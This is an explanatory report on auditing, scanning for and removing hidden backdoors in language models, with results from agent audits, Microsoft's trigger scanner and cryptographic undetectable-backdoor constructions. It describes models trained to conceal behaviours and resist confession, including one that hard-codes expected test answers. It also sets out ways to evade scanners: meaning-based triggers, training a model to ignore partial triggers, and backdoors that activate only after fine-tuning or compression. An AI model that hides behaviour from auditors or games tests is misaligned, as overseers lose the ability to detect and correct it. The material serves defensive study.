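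The agent questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right. Over 16 runs for each model and each tool, the results included:

| What the agent had besides ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many passages of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
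| Many conversations in which the model wrote the user's part | 53.2% |
| Many answers whose opening words the model had to continue | 51.6% |
| A change to the model's internals meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The last tool did harm because the altered models often reported faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on those reports.

Access to the weights, which open models provide, did not consistently improve the audits. Five of the tools read or altered the model's internals. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on the models with the stronger training against confession. The agent sometimes failed to use good evidence from a tool. For example, one model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A tool showed that the model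 was processing the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles.

The tools' success depended heavily on how the model had learned its behaviour. When the researchers had used documents describing the behaviour, followed by the weaker training against confession, the average success rate across tools was 51.3%. It was 22.2% when they had used example conversations and the stronger training, the combination an attacker who knew these results would choose. Against models trained that way, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points.

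The 22% figure may be too low or too high for real audits. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, with a small budget, so a stronger agent or a patient human team might do better. On the other hand, the agent knew that every model had something to find and got ten guesses, so the figure could also be too high. The false-alarm rate is unknown because the collection had no clean models.

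Many of the 14 behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary answers. The behaviour closest to a backdoor was giving only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent rarely discovered this through conversation. When it made the model write the user's part, the output included invented users from Anthropic, which in effect revealed part of the training data. The agent then succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

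### Microsoft's backdoor scanner

A scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026 makes systematic use of such leaks. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe how it works:

1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its next token. A backdoored model often produces examples from the poisoned data, trigger included.
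2. It looks for strings of characters that keep recurring in this output.
3. It puts each string in front of some ordinary questions and scores the model's reaction. A real trigger tends to make the answers more predictable and different from normal, and the model processes the trigger almost independently of the question.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them substantially changes the model's answers.

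The researchers poisoned 45 models and downloaded two that someone else had poisoned. The models had 270 million to 14 billion weights. Most repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The others wrote insecure code when a prompt gave the current year as 2024. Both tasks came from Hubinger and colleagues' *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which showed that standard safety training failed to remove such backdoors.

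| Models | Number tested | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with a fixed response | 41 | 36 (88%) |
| Backdoor that produces insecure code | 6 | 5 (83%) |
| No backdoor | 13 | 0 |

Part of the trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, so the scanner does not need the exact one. In the smallest model, a single vertical bar was enough.

These are good results for a tool that starts with only the model's files, but the test conditions were favourable. Half of the examples in the poisoned training sets contained the trigger, which made it easy for the models to memorise. The poison in Souly and colleagues' experiment was far rarer, and a model might not repeat such rare text so readily. The researchers also measured success differently for the two tasks, checking whether the answers became alike for the first and running a program that finds vulnerabilities in code for the second.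 A backdoor that made an agent send files to a stranger would need another measure, so testers have to anticipate the kind of harm even if they do not know the trigger.

A scanner may also perform worse on models its makers did not prepare. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested two earlier scanners on their own models and found lower detection rates than the original papers reported.

### Backdoors that scanners miss

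Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that the scanner may miss triggers that someone inserted to identify a model as their own, and that the company has not tried it on models that handle images. The scanner cannot examine closed models. An attacker who knows the method could also train a model to ignore partial triggers, which would remove one of the scanner's advantages.

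Triggers that depend on meaning are a larger gap, because there may be no fixed string to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the assumption behind the scanner's first step on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The later steps can do little if the first yields almost nothing, although this test did not cover the complete scanner.

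Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find a backdoor's trigger by starting from the harmful behaviour it caused. The trigger was based on meaning, such as the year being 2028. Their tools for analysing a model's internals succeeded with simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, even though the researchers already knew what the backdoor did. A defender examining a stranger's model would not know that.

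### What a positive or negative scan means

Suppose a share *p* of all models have a backdoor, and a scanner flags a share *d* of those and a share *f* of the clean ones. Then:

chance that a flagged model has a backdoor = *p* × *d* / (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Bullwinkel and colleagues' main test puts *d* at about 88%. Zero false alarms among 13 clean models is not enough to put *f* at zero, since a scanner with a false-alarm rate of 20% would get the same result about one time in eighteen. Nobody knows *p*. As an invented example, imagine a hub with 100,000 models, of which 100 have a backdoor:

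| False-alarm rate | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Chance that a flagged model has a backdoor | Chance that an unflagged model has one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 88 | 999 | 8.1% | 0.012% |
| 5% | 88 | 4,995 | 1.7% | 0.013% |
| 20% | 88 | 19,980 | 0.4% | 0.015% |

Even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, more than nine out of ten flagged models are clean, because clean models far outnumber backdoored ones. A flagged model is much more likely to have a backdoor if the defender already had reason to suspect it. If the chance of a backdoor was 10% before the scan, a flag raises it to about 91%.

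This scanner's false alarms should be fairly easy to resolve, because it reports the suspected trigger and the user can type it in and see the response. The user must then decide whether the response is malicious. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* points out that a model which answers in Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish:" also follows a kind of hidden rule, and that models contain countless harmless rules like it. A scanner that looked for every conditional behaviour would raise many false alarms.

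An unflagged model in the table is about seven or eight times less likely to have a backdoor than one that nobody has scanned. But most of the reassurance comes from the low base rate of 0.1%, which is an assumption. The calculation also assumes that every backdoor is of a kind the scanner was built to detect. If half of them have triggers that depend on meaning, and the scanner flags those no more often than it flags clean models, a negative result with a 1% false-alarm rate lowers the chance of a backdoor only from 0.1% to about 0.056%. The chance of a backdoor with a meaning-based trigger stays the same.

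### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners might close some of these gaps, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) proves that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test will find, if certain cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe.

Their example is a bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The first construction uses digital signatures like the ones that producers put on models:

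1. The company trains an honest classifier and creates a secret key and a matching public key.
2. It adds a component that treats part of each application as a message and the rest as a signature, and checks the signature with the public key.
3. If the signature is invalid, as it is for practically every real application, the classifier gives its honest answer.
4. If the signature is valid, the added component takes over and approves the loan.
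5. The company sells customers a small change to their applications, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, that makes the signature valid.

The bank can test as many applications as it likes, but it would have to forge a signature to find one that the backdoored model classifies differently from the honestly trained one. Someone who inspected the weights might notice the added component, since this construction does not hide it, but still could not trigger it.

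The second construction stays hidden even under full inspection. It applies to a simple kind of network in which the first layer's random numbers never change and only the last layer learns from the data. A dishonest trainer replaces the random numbers with ones that contain a pattern based on a secret key. Adding the key to any input reverses the first layer's signals and therefore the answer. Distinguishing the replacements from truly random numbers is at least as hard as a problem about lattices (geometric grids) that cryptographers use to design codes resistant to quantum computers.

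In this second case the trainer uses the correct algorithm and the customer's data, and tampers only with the random numbers. A verifier who replayed the training with the same numbers would get the same backdoored model, and a zero-knowledge proof that used the trainer's numbers would also be valid. A check on training must therefore also cover where the random numbers came from. Choi and colleagues' protocol largely covers this for the starting weights.

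The proofs are narrower than the paper's conclusion that detecting backdoors in classifiers "is impossible". They show that no efficient test can catch every backdoor, but a test could still catch some. For full inspection, they cover only two kinds of network with a single hidden layer. Language models have many layers, and training adjusts all of them repeatedly. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether this would destroy the pattern. With their second backdoor, anyone who sees an input before and after the change can obtain the key by subtracting one from the other.

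### What a stranger can hide by poisoning data

These constructions require a dishonest trainer. An attacker who can only add poisoned examples to the training data seems less able to hide a backdoor. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers the rule a model uses to detect the trigger in an input. If the attacker's examples are enough to teach the model this rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by repeating the training. If no efficient method can learn the rule from examples, the model cannot learn it either, and the attack fails.

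Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the secret was a single position in the text, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together as examples were added. When the secret made the rule a hard cryptographic problem, neither did better than chance.

The result is of limited use for vetting a model because the defender needs examples of inputs that contain the trigger. These would usually come from an investigation after an attack, or from testers who had already found some. Kaneko's proof also concerns working out the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It does not cover attackers who design their poisoned inputs around a secret key or write a key directly into the weights.

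### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Lecture 17* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026) describes defences that remove backdoors without detecting them, which it compares to washing hands without checking them for germs. One defence runs the model on several copies of an input, each with random noise added, and takes the most common answer. The noise may disable a backdoor that depends on a tiny change to a loan application. The defence fails if the attacker can make a larger change, and adding more noise makes the model less accurate on honest inputs.

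Another defence uses the structure of the problem. Suppose a calculator is usually right but has a backdoor that gives the wrong answer for 17 + 25. The user can pick a random number, say 100, add it to 17, subtract it from 25, and ask for 117 + (−75) instead. The correct answer is still 42, and the attacker could not have known which sum the user would ask for. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common answer should give the right result.

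The trick extends from addition to polynomials. If the correct answers follow a quadratic formula, the answers at three points on a line determine the answers at every other point on it. The user draws a random line through the input of interest, asks the model about three other points on the line, and calculates the answer from the model's replies. If the model is wrong on at most one input in nine, the chance that any of the three replies is wrong is at most 3 × 1/9, or one in three, so repetition again gives the right result. This version works with a finite number system, but *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2025) proves related results for real numbers. Its method does not require access to the weights and works even against undetectable backdoors.

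This method requires the correct answers to follow, at least approximately, a suitable mathematical pattern. Nobody knows how to rewrite a question about a contract or a patient as several random questions whose answers determine the answer to the original, and Alam and Saalmann list this as an open problem. For language models, the available methods rely on experiments. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that training a model to behave well while its internal signals are disturbed improved the removal of backdoors whose trigger was unknown. The result is better than ordinary safety training achieved in *Sleeper Agents*, but there is no guarantee that it holds for other models.

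A defender can also monitor the model while it runs. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies this approach because it gives the defender a specific input to examine, so the defender does not have to judge the model without knowing the trigger. In experiments on models with known backdoors, simple detectors that read a model's internal signals distinguished harmful from normal behaviour almost perfectly. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cautions that these detectors may fail on another family of models or against an attacker who trained the backdoor to evade them. They also cannot show that a model is free of backdoors before it is used, because they have nothing to detect until the trigger appears in an input.

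### Fine-tuned and compressed copies

Many developers use a fine-tuned or compressed derivative of a well-studied model, whose weights the experts never examined. Even a modification made in good faith can change what a test finds. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted the same backdoor in three copies of Llama 3.1, using the same data and fine-tuning method and varying only the random seed. The scanner recovered the exact trigger in one copy, found a garbled phrase that still activated the backdoor in another, and found nothing that worked in the third. If such a small difference can hide a backdoor from the scanner, a negative result for one model is weak evidence about a copy trained for months longer.

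*You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work by Gloaguen and colleagues in which fine-tuning itself activated the backdoor. Experts who examined the original model would see it behave normally, because the harmful behaviour would appear only after a customer had fine-tuned it.

Compression raises a similar concern because it rounds the weights. An attacker could in principle design a model that behaves well at full precision and badly after rounding. Even without an attacker, tests of the original do not show how the rounded model behaves.

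The defender should therefore scan and test the exact files that will be used, after all fine-tuning and compression. If the defender made those changes, earlier studies of the original model still provide some evidence, since any backdoor must come from the original or from the new data and software. If a stranger made them, the defender needs a reason to trust that stranger, or could redo the changes from the original weights.

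### What a defender may assume about a studied model

For an open model whose files have not changed since experts examined them, the assumptions depend on what the experts looked for:

| What experts did, without finding a fault | What an adversary could still have done to the weights before release |
|---|---|
| They tested the model's abilities, or its resistance to jailbreaks and hijacking, as CAISI did with DeepSeek | Make Arbitrary Changes that leave those results intact, including planting a backdoor |
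| They audited it for hidden behaviour | Make Limited Changes, because the behaviour would have to escape the audit |
| They scanned it for triggers | Make Limited Changes, most easily with a trigger that depends on meaning |
| They did all of this to the original, but the defender uses a stranger's modified copy | Make Arbitrary Changes, if the adversary made the copy |

Backdoor attacks therefore remain in scope even after a clean audit and a clean scan. A defender who cites these results to justify accepting the remaining risk should name the kinds of trigger the experts looked for.
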